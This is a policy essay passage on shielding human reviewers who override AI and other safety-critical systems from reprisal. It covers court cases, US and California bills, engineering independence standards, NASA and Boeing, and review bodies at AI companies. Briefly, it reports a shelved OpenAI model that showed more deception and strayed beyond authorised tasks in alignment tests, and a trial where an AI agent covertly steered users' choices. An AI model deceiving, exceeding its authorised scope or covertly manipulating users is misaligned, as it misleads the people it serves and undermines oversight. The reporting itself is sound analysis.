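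The difference matters most when an employer conceals its motive. Where only the EU rule applies, the officer has to show that the reorganisation was a pretext. Under the German rule, even a real reorganisation does not justify dismissal, so no one has to establish the employer's motive.

*X-FAB Dresden* (2023) concerned the opposite risk, that strong protection keeps the wrong person in the post. The data protection officer at the chip manufacturer X-FAB also chaired its works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as officer at the request of the regional data protection authority. The Court again accepted the German protection, but it also held that an officer has a conflict of interest if another role involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. The German Federal Labour Court later decided that chairing the works council was typically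 incompatible with being data protection officer, and that the company could remove him.

By the same reasoning, a reviewer of an AI system should not also be responsible for meeting its release deadline. German employers can remove an officer for a serious reason, but they have to give the reason and defend it in court. The cases therefore also weaken the objection that job protection makes bad reviewers impossible to remove.

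### An American bill for clinicians

The most detailed proposal to protect overrides is the *Right to Override Act*, a bill that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Senate on 9 October 2025. It covers health workers who use software that supports clinical decisions. It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the software's output, whether the decision is to give more care or less.

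Employers would have to let clinicians override the software when the clinicians judge it appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. They could not take an "adverse employment action" against a clinician for doing so. The definition of that term has eleven parts, including dismissal, a retaliatory investigation, a heavier work schedule, a missed promotion, lost access to training and a poor performance review. The last part covers any other action or inaction that leaves the clinician materially worse off.

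The bill would also cover licensed staff who decide whether an insurer will pay for treatment, so naviHealth's case managers would probably qualify. Those who say they could only make recommendations would have a weaker case, because the bill protects decisions.

An employer's policy would also have to prohibit sharing data that shows how often an identifiable clinician overrides the software. This would make targets like naviHealth's hard to enforce, but it would also make a nurse who overrides the software at random as hard to spot as one who does so with good reason. The employer could still study how well the software performs, and the data could still be shared in a malpractice lawsuit.

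Each employer that uses such software would need a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, including representatives of any clinicians' union. It would meet at least every three months and suggest improvements. The employer would have to consider the suggestions but could reject them, so the committee could draw attention to a pattern of reprisals but could not stop it.

A clinician who faced retaliation could complain to the Labor Department or sue in federal court. The department could fine the employer up to $76,987 for a first violation and ten times as much for a repeat. A court could order temporary reinstatement while the case continued, which would matter to someone who can't afford to be out of work for years. Employers could not require clinicians to take these disputes to private arbitration.

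Under the bill, a person punished for overriding a system would be awarded $5,000 to $20,000 on top of lost pay. The range would be higher, $10,000 to $100,000, for a person who faced retaliation for complaining of a violation.

It would not protect a clinician from a patient's malpractice claim. That seems right, since its purpose is to protect clinicians from their employers rather than from the people they treat. But a cautious nurse would still have a reason to follow the software when she is unsure.

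The Senate sent the bill to its health committee the day it was introduced. It will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both chambers pass it first.

### California passes a bill and the governor vetoes it

California came closer to enacting such a law. The bill's final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have prohibited an employer from retaliating against a worker in direct patient care "based solely on" the worker's decision to override or rely on clinical software. It would not have covered insurance staff who never treat patients.

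Under the second part of the bill, if software harmed a patient, neither the company that built it nor the hospital that used it could have escaped liability by arguing that a nurse's failure to override the output broke the chain of causation. They could still have argued that the nurse was partly at fault. This was meant to stop companies from shifting the blame for their software's failures onto clinicians.

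Liz Ortega, who wrote AB 2575, said employers were pressing health workers to defer to systems that may be opaque, wrong or biased (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2575 (Ortega)*, 2026). National Nurses United made a similar case in *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, which describes nurses as a last line of defence who catch errors every day. The union's statement gives no count of nurses whom employers had punished for overriding a system, so it shows that nurses wanted the protection but not how often they needed it.

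Hospitals, insurers and the state's main medical association opposed the bill. In August, the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argued that health workers would gain "unrestrained authority" to override software without supervision, and that hospitals would risk liability if they tried to correct a clinician's mistake through peer review or discipline. If a nurse ignored a correct warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the patient died, the hospital would have good reason to discipline her, but she could describe the discipline as punishment for an override.

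The final text answered part of this objection by keeping the worker's duty to meet the normal standard of care and follow the employer's written policies, except policies that required deference to the software. A hospital could therefore have disciplined the nurse for poor care. It could also have disciplined a nurse whose override was right by finding another rule she had broken.

According to the committee's summary, the April version of the bill banned retaliation based on an override. The final wording banned only retaliation based "solely" on an override, so an employer with both a lawful and an unlawful reason for a dismissal would have had a good defence.

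The bill nearly failed before it reached the governor. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* (2026) records that the state Senate voted 18 to 10 in favour on 28 August, three votes short of the majority it needed, because 12 senators did not vote. The Senate agreed to reconsider and passed an amended version three days later. The Assembly approved it 51 to 16.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, he objected that the "solely" standard was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, who would have enforced the law, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. He praised the bill's aims and urged the legislature to return to the subject.

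His first objection is sound, since one can rarely prove that an employer had only one motive. But this is a reason to use a different standard, and American law already has one. The second objection is harder to answer. The bill stated that the Commissioner need not decide whether the worker had met the standard of care. Yet if a hospital says it dismissed a nurse for careless treatment, someone has to judge whether the treatment was careless. Outside clinicians could advise the Commissioner on that.

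Newsom did sign most of the other AI bills that unions wanted. Johnson (2026) counts seven out of nine in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*. From 2027, one of them, AB 1979, will require California hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed staff use independent judgment when software informs a patient's care. Another, SB 947, will bar employers from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone, and will require a human to support the decision with other evidence. As Holland & Knight describe them, both laws rely on a person's judgment, but neither includes the protection for overrides that Newsom vetoed. A nurse who is punished for overriding the software will therefore have to look for protection in older laws.

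### Refusing is different from reporting

Most of those older laws protect whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing. They help a reviewer who reports that her employer is breaking the law. But many refusals involve no wrongdoing to report. For example, a reviewer may refuse to approve a model because she thinks the tests were too short, while her manager honestly thinks they were long enough.

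California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to companies that develop the most advanced AI models. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many reviewers of model releases. They may report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

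The report must concern a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic" risk, which the act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A reviewer who blocks a model because it gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time would struggle to show that the risk meets that definition. The final version also dropped contractors, whom an earlier draft included.

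A reviewer can improve her position by writing to a manager, before she refuses, that she believes the release poses a danger of this kind. She has then made a report as well as a refusal. If the company dismisses her, though, it can say that it did so because of the refusal and not the report.

EU law protects more people, because the Whistleblower Directive of 2019 covers contractors, trainees and job applicants as well as employees. Once a person shows that she made a protected report and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for justified reasons unrelated to the report. Since 2 August 2026 this protection has extended to reports of breaches of the AI Act. But the breach must be of a duty that already applies, and most duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. A recruiter who complains today that she has no authority to correct a ranking may be describing something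 that won't be illegal until December 2027.

Some laws also protect refusal, but within similar limits. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for refusing to take part in illegal activity. It may protect a nurse who refuses an insurer's order to end a patient's care in violation of Medicare's rules, but it probably doesn't protect her if the rules leave room for judgment and she simply disagrees with her employer.

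The armed forces have the same gap. Section 1034 of title 10 of the US Code protects service members who report suspected illegality or serious danger to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. A military lawyer who says that a planned strike would be a war crime might be protected. But a lawyer who only advises waiting because the intelligence behind an AI-recommended target looks thin has not reported a crime or a specific danger. The law gives no right to sue for damages, so even a service member with a good claim must go through inspectors and boards that correct military records.

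*Murray v. UBS Securities*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2024, shows how a whistleblower law can protect a reviewer. Trevor Murray analysed the commercial mortgage market for the bank UBS, and securities rules required him to certify that his published reports reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that traders at the bank were pressing him to slant them. UBS dismissed him in February 2012, shortly after giving him a strong performance review. Murray could sue under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects employees who report fraud at public companies, because he had complained about conduct he believed was illegal. If he had kept writing reports the traders disliked but never mentioned the pressure, he would have had no complaint on which to base a claim.

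The Court ruled unanimously that Murray had to prove that his complaint contributed to his dismissal, but not that UBS meant to retaliate. UBS could still win if it showed by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. The Right to Override Act would apply the same rule to complaints filed with the Labor Department.

### One dismissal under three laws

A hypothetical nurse at a California hospital checks software that recommends when patients should go home. In one month she overrides it 30 times. Her manager complains in an email about her override rate, and six weeks later the hospital dismisses her for late paperwork. Her paperwork was late, but so was the paperwork of many of her colleagues, because they all have too many patients.

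The table compares what would happen under AB 2575, had Newsom signed it, and under the Right to Override Act, if Congress passed it. The third column shows the same events at a delivery platform in the EU, where the reviewer checks account suspensions instead of discharges.

| | AB 2575 | Right to Override Act | Platform Work Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove the motive | The override must be the only reason; the employer may offer evidence of others | She shows that the override contributed; the employer must then prove that it would have dismissed her anyway | National law decides; the rule that shifts the burden to the platform covers couriers |
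| How soon she could get relief | The Labor Commissioner could order temporary relief during an investigation; no deadline for a final decision | A court could reinstate her temporarily; no deadline for a final decision | National law decides |
| What she could recover | What the Commissioner's existing procedures allow | Lost pay or up to three times her losses, $5,000 to $20,000, legal fees, and possibly her job | National law decides; any fine goes to the state |
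| Whether a contractor is covered | Unclear; the bill does not define "worker" | Yes, including a doctor who only has the right to admit patients | Probably, since the text covers dismissal "or its equivalent" |

She would probably lose under AB 2575 because the override was not the hospital's only reason for punishing her. Her late paperwork was another, even if the hospital would never have looked at it without the override.

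She would have a good chance of winning under the Right to Override Act. The email suggests that her overrides contributed to the dismissal, so the hospital would have to show that it would have dismissed her for the paperwork alone. That will be difficult if four colleagues with equally late paperwork still have their jobs. However, the bill applies this rule to complaints made to the Labor Department and doesn't specify a rule for lawsuits, so if she went straight to court, a judge would first have to decide which rule to use.

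The reviewer at the delivery platform has the clearest right not to be dismissed, but the outcome depends on which country she works in. If that country hasn't passed its law yet, she would have to rely on general protection against unfair dismissal, which varies widely across the EU. If it adopted something like Germany's rule for data protection officers, the platform would need a serious reason to dismiss her, and late paperwork in an overloaded office is unlikely to be one.

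None of the three sets a deadline for a final decision, and Murray's case shows how long that can take. A jury found in his favour in 2017 and awarded him about $900,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not told the jury to look for retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2024. In February 2025 the appeals court threw out the verdict again on different grounds and ordered a new trial, 13 years after UBS dismissed him. Temporary reinstatement would help someone in his position more than a large award at the end.

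### How often do such claims succeed?

Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of claims under Sarbanes-Oxley in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). The Labor Department's investigators ruled for the employee in 3.6 per cent of cases. Of the employees who appealed to an administrative judge, 6.5 per cent won. The employees already had the same lenient rule on motive that the Right to Override Act would adopt. Moberly attributes the low win rates partly to officials who read the law narrowly and investigators who misapplied the burden of proof.

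These figures are old, and they don't show that 96 per cent of the employees had suffered a reprisal and failed to prove it. Some claims were surely weak, and employers have a reason to settle the strongest ones before anyone rules on them. Still, a reviewer deciding whether to refuse would be unwise to count on winning.

The earlier model gives a rough estimate of how much such a law would change the reviewer's decision. In that model, a one-in-ten chance of dismissal made *R* equal to 4, and she approved 32 of 50 unsafe cases. If the law gives her a one-in-ten chance of full compensation after dismissal, which is generous by Moberly's figures, *R* falls to 3.6 and she approves 31.

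Now suppose that nobody wins compensation, but employers fear the law enough to dismiss half as many people for refusing. *R* falls to 2, and she approves about 25. Such a law therefore protects the public mainly by preventing dismissals, but an employer who knows that few claims succeed has little reason to change. A just-cause rule has an advantage here because the employer needs a serious reason to dismiss her, and she doesn't have to prove her manager's motive.

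## Who appoints, pays and can remove the reviewer

Under a law against reprisal, an employer can still punish a reviewer, who can then sue. An alternative is to remove the employer's means of punishing her. This lowers *R*, the expected harm to her from refusing, before she starts a review, and she doesn't have to win in court to benefit. But employers have many ways to reward and punish, so removing one is seldom enough.

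### Eight arrangements and what they cost

Whoever appoints the reviewer can avoid trouble by choosing someone who never refuses. To prevent this, the choice has to go to someone who gains nothing from an approval. American law has partly done this since 2002 for the auditors of companies listed on a stock exchange. A committee of outside directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, instead of the executives whose accounts the auditor checks. But outsiders may know less about who is good at the job, and they can have their own agendas.

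A fixed term protects a reviewer from sudden dismissal but not from a refusal to renew. The Australian government did not renew Terry Carney's seat on the tribunal after he ruled against Robodebt, though the ruling may not have been the reason. A single long term without renewal removes that threat too, but it keeps a bad reviewer in place for years and forces a good one to leave. As her term runs out, a reviewer also has to think about her next employer, which may be a company she reviews. If a panel of five staggers its terms so that one member leaves each year, an appointer who wants to replace a majority must wait for three vacancies.

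Rules on removal limit the grounds for dismissing a reviewer early, for example to incompetence or a conflict of interest. They make it harder to remove a reviewer on a pretext, but only if someone enforces them in time. Inspectors general investigate waste and misconduct inside US federal agencies. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law required. That September a federal judge found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the eight inspectors who had sued.

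An employer that can't dismiss a reviewer can still cut her staff and her testing budget. A budget fixed for several years prevents this, and so does a levy that every company in an industry must pay regardless of what the reviewer finds. Both make it harder to reduce spending when there is less to review, or to increase it when the workload grows.

The reviewer's reporting line determines who writes her appraisal and recommends her for promotion, so it should not include anyone whose bonus depends on the release date. But a reviewer outside the product team hears about problems later and has fewer colleagues who will explain how the system works.

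Even when every reviewer is protected from punishment, a manager can send the awkward cases to the most lenient one. Assigning reviewers at random prevents this, and it was one of the reforms that together made pollution auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully. The random choice has to be among people qualified to review the case, and a small field may have only two or three.

When a panel votes in secret, nobody outside it knows who refused, unless the vote was unanimous. A panel can also make better decisions. In the earlier model, a reviewer with nothing to fear approved 12 of 50 unsafe cases and blocked 89 of 950 safe ones. If three such reviewers decide by majority and make their errors independently, they approve about 8 unsafe cases and block about 23 safe ones. But if the employer fills one of the three seats with someone who always approves, the other two must both vote to block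 a case to stop it, and the panel approves about 22 unsafe cases.

The EDPS distinguishes between a second reviewer who checks the first one's decision and two reviewers who decide in parallel, neither knowing the other's answer. Deciding in parallel reduces the influence of one reviewer's judgment on the other's. It also prevents a manager who has pressured one reviewer into approving from using that approval to persuade the other.

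If reviewers publish their reasons, an employer can't hide a refusal, and it will face questions if it dismisses someone soon after a well-argued refusal. However, the reasons may reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and a named author is an easy target for public abuse. A panel can reduce these risks by publishing in its own name and after a delay. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a proposal for controlling software agents, usefully requires the record to read "waived", not "pass", when someone in charge sets aside a failed check. A manager can still go ahead, but can't claim that the reviewer agreed.

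### How engineers match independence to risk

Few organisations can afford all eight arrangements for every decision. Engineers face the same problem with safety equipment, and their standards require more independence where a failure would do more harm.

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic systems that keep dangerous equipment safe, such as the control that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank rises too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published it in 1998. Designers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that rarely has to act, SIL 1 means reducing the risk at least tenfold, and SIL 4 at least ten-thousandfold. An assessor then judges whether the system achieves its level. Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* reproduces the standard's 2010 rules on who may be the assessor.

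| Required level | Least independent assessor allowed | Preferable in harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), an American adaptation for mining equipment, defines an independent person as someone who has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the work. A third party must be separate "by management and other resources". The document also lists factors that can justify more independence, including complexity, a novel design, new technology and a lack of experience with anything similar. Most of these factors apply to a new frontier AI model.

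The assessor can work for the same company as the developers. According to guidance from the IEC's website, quoted in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a firm's own specialists can count as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the main developers. But a small firm may have to look outside the company even for one independent person.

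An assessment is fairly cheap. According to Lundteigen's university text *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, one or two people typically need a few days to prepare and another day or two for the visit and interviews. Independence becomes expensive when a company thinks of it too late. Intertek's *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026) describes companies that notice the lack of independence only after the assessors belong to the delivery team and the reporting lines are fixed. Intertek has an interest in this advice because it sells independent assessments, but AI companies could easily make the same mistake.

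ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, grades independence from I0 to I3. 42how's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, a machine-translated trade article, describes the levels. At I0 the check is only advisable, but if it is done, someone other than the work's author must do it. At I1 the check is required. At I2 the checker must also come from another team and report to a different direct superior. At I3 the checker must come from another department or organisation that is independent in management, resources and release authority (the power to approve a product for production).

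The stated purpose of these rules is mainly to prevent people from approving their own mistakes. I3 also protects the checker from reprisal, because someone who controls neither her management nor her resources has few ways to punish her.

The car industry enforces ISO 26262 largely through contracts. The *Best Practice Guideline* from ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, notes that most contracts with suppliers of car electronics require compliance, so a supplier that skips an independent assessment risks breaching its contract. According to *Design Assurance Evaluation of Microcontrollers for safety critical Avionics* (2018), no government authority is responsible for compliance, and the standard does not describe the relationship between a company and the body that certifies it. A supplier can therefore meet the rules on independence inside the company and still choose its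 own certifier.

Separation also doesn't guarantee that two people will make different mistakes. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, cite a classic experiment in which separately developed versions of a program failed in correlated ways. They also tested AI coding agents on programs containing 46 planted faults. An AI verifier that had not seen the builder's reasoning found more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from a different company did not raise the number.

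This experiment concerns bias rather than reprisal, because coding agents have no jobs to lose. But Sion and April also require what they call incentive independence, because a verifier rewarded for every successful release has the same incentive as the builder. A human reviewer who receives a bonus on launch day has that incentive too.

### Boeing: reviewers on the company payroll

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some of an aircraft manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking of a new aircraft on its behalf. At Boeing, the FAA used to appoint these engineers individually and deal with them directly. From 2009, Boeing selected them and its managers supervised them.

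Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. The US House transportation committee investigated and in 2020 published figures from a survey of engineers that Boeing had conducted in November 2016. Of those who responded, 39 per cent had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were concerned about the consequences of reporting it.

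The survey doesn't show that anyone approved an unsafe design out of fear, and people who had felt pressure may have been either more likely or less likely than others to respond. But it is one of the few sources in this field that measured fear of reprisal among people with real power over a product. It also gave Boeing evidence of the problem almost two years before the first crash.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Since 2022 the FAA has had to approve each engineer whom Boeing newly selects for this work. The act also lets the engineers contact FAA staff directly, and supervisors who harass or threaten them can face a civil fine. Boeing still employs and pays the engineers.

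An expert panel required by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the management of these engineers, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation. Managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and through the ranking that determines whom the company lays off first. A ban on threats does little about that ranking, because a manager can use it without threatening anyone, and the harm comes in the next downturn, when the company has an ordinary reason to lay people off.

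The FAA could employ all the engineers itself. In March 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told a Senate committee that this would take roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. A cheaper option would be to leave them at Boeing but let the FAA decide their pay rises and layoff ranking, at Boeing's expense. Boeing would lose some control over its wage bill, and the FAA would have to judge people it sees only part of the time.

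### NASA: a separate budget and chain of command

In January 2003 a piece of foam struck the wing of the space shuttle Columbia during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked three times for images of the damage, but managers did not pursue the requests. Columbia broke up on its return on 1 February, killing all seven people on board.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when normally others had to prove it was safe. They couldn't show it was unsafe without the images. The shuttle's safety staff also depended on the shuttle programme for money, so the managers they checked controlled their resources.

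The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's schedule or costs. NASA began setting this up in 2004 and revised it in 2006. The engineering, safety and medical staff who hold technical authority now have funding that the programmes don't control. They can take disagreements up a separate chain of command that meets the programme's chain only at NASA's administrator.

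In June 2006, soon after the new arrangement began, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could take refuge on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely in July, though one safe flight does not show that the objection was wrong.

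Both men kept their posts, and Scolese became associate administrator the following year. Griffin knew what he was overruling, and it was public knowledge that the decision was his. Days before the launch, Charles Camarda lost his job as head of engineering at NASA's Johnson Space Center and moved to another part of the agency. He told colleagues that he had been fired after refusing to give up his place on the team managing the mission. Whether his technical views were the reason is disputed. He worked lower down and closer to the programme than they did, and his case suggests that the new structure protected people at the top better than it protected their subordinates.

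In 2024 NASA had to decide whether two astronauts should return from the space station in Boeing's Starliner capsule, which had suffered thruster failures and helium leaks on the way up. Boeing argued that the capsule was safe. After weeks of open disagreement among engineers, NASA's organisations agreed in August that it should return empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in another company's spacecraft the following March. The decision embarrassed an important contractor and was expensive for NASA, so it is good evidence that reviewers and managers there can refuse. It doesn't show how much the separate budget contributed, because everyone involved also remembered the Columbia disaster.

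At NASA, funding from headquarters protects reviewers from programme managers, but not from whoever runs the agency. In July 2025 more than 280 current and former employees, many anonymously, signed the Voyager Declaration, a letter protesting against cuts at the agency. They also objected to changing the technical authority for any reason other than safety.

### Review bodies at AI companies

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay or halt the release of a model. When OpenAI created the committee in 2024, its members included the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI removed him from the committee that September. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit organisation that controls the company. In October 2025, as part of a corporate restructuring, OpenAI promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would keep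 its power to delay or halt releases. OpenAI also agreed that the committee's chair would not sit on the company's own board.

The chair's position removes one conflict of interest, but most of the other members also sat on the company's board at the time. The foundation, which chooses the committee, held about 26 per cent of the company after the restructuring, so it becomes richer when OpenAI's products sell. It can spend that money only on its mission, so the conflict is milder than one created by a personal shareholding.

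OpenAI's history shows that a formal power may be of little use. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman had returned and most of the directors who dismissed him had left the board. No investor had the legal right to remove those directors, but the company could not function without its staff. Since then, members of the committee have had reason to wonder what would happen if they blocked a product that mattered to the staff as much as Altman did.

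Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board but does not approve individual releases. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees served one-year terms and chose their own successors. According to Fortune's October 2026 account of the company's filing to go public, trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, and the trust's power has no end date. But the terms can still be amended, and a share held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else.

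The trust's independence therefore affects a release only indirectly, through the directors it elects. Under the safety policy that Anthropic adopted in October 2024, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer decided whether to deploy a model. The company appointed Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, as the scaling officer. A co-founder is harder to dismiss than an ordinary employee, so his *R* may be low. But he also has a large personal stake in the company, which in one respect makes him less independent than a salaried reviewer.

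The newest review bodies result from voluntary commitments to the White House. In December 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

| Reviewer | Who chooses | Financial tie to the company | Who can end the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The foundation's board, from among its directors | The foundation owns a large stake | The same board |
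| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees | Trustees may not directly hold stock | The other trustees, by not re-electing a member |
| Internal safety teams at the six companies | The company | Salaries | The company |
| Outside auditors at the six companies | The company | Fees | The company, by hiring another firm |

Unless the detailed terms prevent it, each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as Gujarat's factories once did, even though the word "outside" makes the auditors seem the most independent of the four. Companies also have to hire their auditors before anyone has settled what to check, because the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027. Sion and April propose the opposite order for software, where people agree on what counts as evidence before they start building.

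The companies could fix the first problem without a new law by copying Gujarat's reform. They would pay auditors from a common fund, and someone outside the industry would assign the auditors at random for terms of several years. Deciding who should make the assignments would be harder. The obvious candidate is CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, but it answers to officials who have their own interests in particular companies. There may also be too few firms able to do the audits for random assignment to make much difference.

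#### The model that OpenAI didn't release

Internal reviewers sometimes refuse even without any of these protections. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

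This is a counter-example to the claim that employees can't stop a product. OpenAI gave up a flagship release at a time of intense competition and publicly admitted the reason. However, the case disproves only the strongest version of the claim. The threshold model also predicts refusals when the evidence is strong and *R* is moderate. Customers would quickly have noticed an agent that went beyond its instructions, so managers had their own reasons to agree with the testers. The loss was also limited, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder case would be a model with no replacement and a danger that customers couldn't see.

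### Who reviews a secure reviewer?

Making it impossible to dismiss a reviewer also creates risks. She may stop reading the files carefully, grow too friendly with the company she reviews, or block everything because she faces no consequences for refusing.

Johann Laux, a legal scholar, addresses this problem with a proposal he calls "institutionalised distrust". He borrows the idea from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust a democracy because its elections, courts and divided powers assume that officials may fail or abuse their position. Laux applies the same suspicion to human reviewers of AI, doubting both their competence and their motives. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

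- Justification: organisations explain in detail why they use an automated system and what they expect from it.
- Periodic mandates: auditors and review panels serve limited terms or rotate.
- Collective decisions: several people or bodies take part, so that one person's bias or bad incentive matters less.
- Limited competence: each reviewing body has a narrow task and can't take over other decisions.
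- Justiciability and accountability: people affected by a decision can challenge it in court.
- Transparency: the organisation discloses how the review works, whether it relies on AI itself, and how well it performs in tests.

Laux recognises that the principles can conflict. Rotation keeps auditors from becoming dependent on a client, but it also removes them just as they have learned how the client's systems work. He wrote mainly for public institutions, where the demand for justification is strongest, and he offers the principles as a framework, not a guarantee. The EDPS warns, based on research on discrimination, that distrust of individual reviewers may achieve little if the organisation's norms are biased. Three reviewers who share a prejudice will mostly agree.

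Several of these principles address the worry about secure reviewers. Publishing reasons for approvals as well as refusals guards against carelessness. A fixed term limits how long a careless reviewer can stay. Combined with a ban on later working for the companies she reviewed, it also makes her less likely to grow too close to them.

Another helpful rule from engineering is that a verifier may demonstrate a fault but not repair it. Sion and April follow this rule because a verifier who makes repairs becomes a second builder. *What is Independent Safety Assessment (ISA)?* (ISA Working Group, 2011) still allows an independent assessor to give general guidance, particularly early in a project. A developer who learns early what evidence the reviewer will want is less likely to face a refusal later.

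Companies need a way to appeal an obstructive reviewer's refusals, and the earlier model suggests they would often have good reason to use it. In that model, a reviewer with nothing to fear blocks about 38 of the 50 unsafe cases but also 89 safe ones, so seven in ten of her refusals stop something harmless. Her behaviour is still reasonable, since she counts a harmful approval as ten times worse than a needless block.

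Suppose that every refusal goes to an appeal body with no stake in the result. The body obtains a second, independent piece of evidence as good as the first, and gives the same relative weight as the reviewer did to releasing an unsafe case and blocking a safe one. It would release about 61 of the 89 safe cases she had refused and only one or two of the 38 unsafe ones, overturning about half of her refusals. An employer that treated these reversals as proof of obstruction would be punishing her for decisions that were correct given the evidence she had.

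The appeal body also needs a rule for missing evidence. It is fair to ask a reviewer for her reasons, but asking her to prove the danger can repeat NASA's mistake with Columbia, when engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe. If she requested a test and the company didn't run it, that should count in favor of upholding her refusal. Sion and April's assurance reports similarly list what nobody has verified separately from what failed.

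A deadline for appeals keeps a long dispute from acting as a veto. The appeals body should also be able to hear complaints about approvals, from people the system affects or from staff who think a colleague approved too much. If only the company can appeal, the process can correct needless refusals but not unsafe approvals, and reviewers who want to avoid being overruled have another reason to approve.

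## How to test whether a reviewer is free to refuse

A protected budget or a right of appeal does little if reviewers don't trust it. To learn whether they do, an organisation has to look at how they decide. It usually already has one measure of this, the override rate.

### Why the override rate proves little

Suppose three offices each review 2,000 outputs of an AI system and override 35 of them, in every case correctly.

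| | Accurate system | Inattentive reviewer | Frightened reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes | 38 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors the reviewer notices | 35 | 35 | 75 |
| Errors the reviewer overrides | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Errors that take effect | 3 | 65 | 65 |

The override rate is 1.75 per cent in all three offices, so a director who sees only that figure can't tell which kind of office she runs. Poland's job centres also had a low override rate, but that alone doesn't show which of the three kinds they were.

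A high correction rate doesn't prove that review is good, so *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading individual cases as well as counting corrections. It adds that people may rarely object to a system's decisions about them because they don't know the procedure or fear that a complaint will count against them.

People can also agree with a machine for reasons other than fear. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which participants chose, 86 per cent of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour.

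The first step is to find out how often the system is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, compares the reviewer's override rate with the system's measured error rate. According to the framework, someone who never overrides a system known to make errors is not reviewing. To measure the error rate, people with no stake in the result can recheck a random sample of outputs, including approved ones. If they recheck 400 and find 20 errors, the system errs in about 5 per cent of cases, give or take 2 percentage points.

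That is enough to tell the first office in the table from the other two. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI companies also log whether each defect was found during review, after review but before the product was in use, or once it was in use. Many late discoveries suggest that the review isn't working, but they don't show whether the reviewer missed the defects or kept quiet about them.

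### Seeded cases and the rule of three

A seeded case is a case that testers know is unsafe and place among real ones without telling the reviewer, so they can count every approval of it as a failure. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray images. American clinical laboratories must process samples whose known results are withheld from them, alongside samples from real patients.

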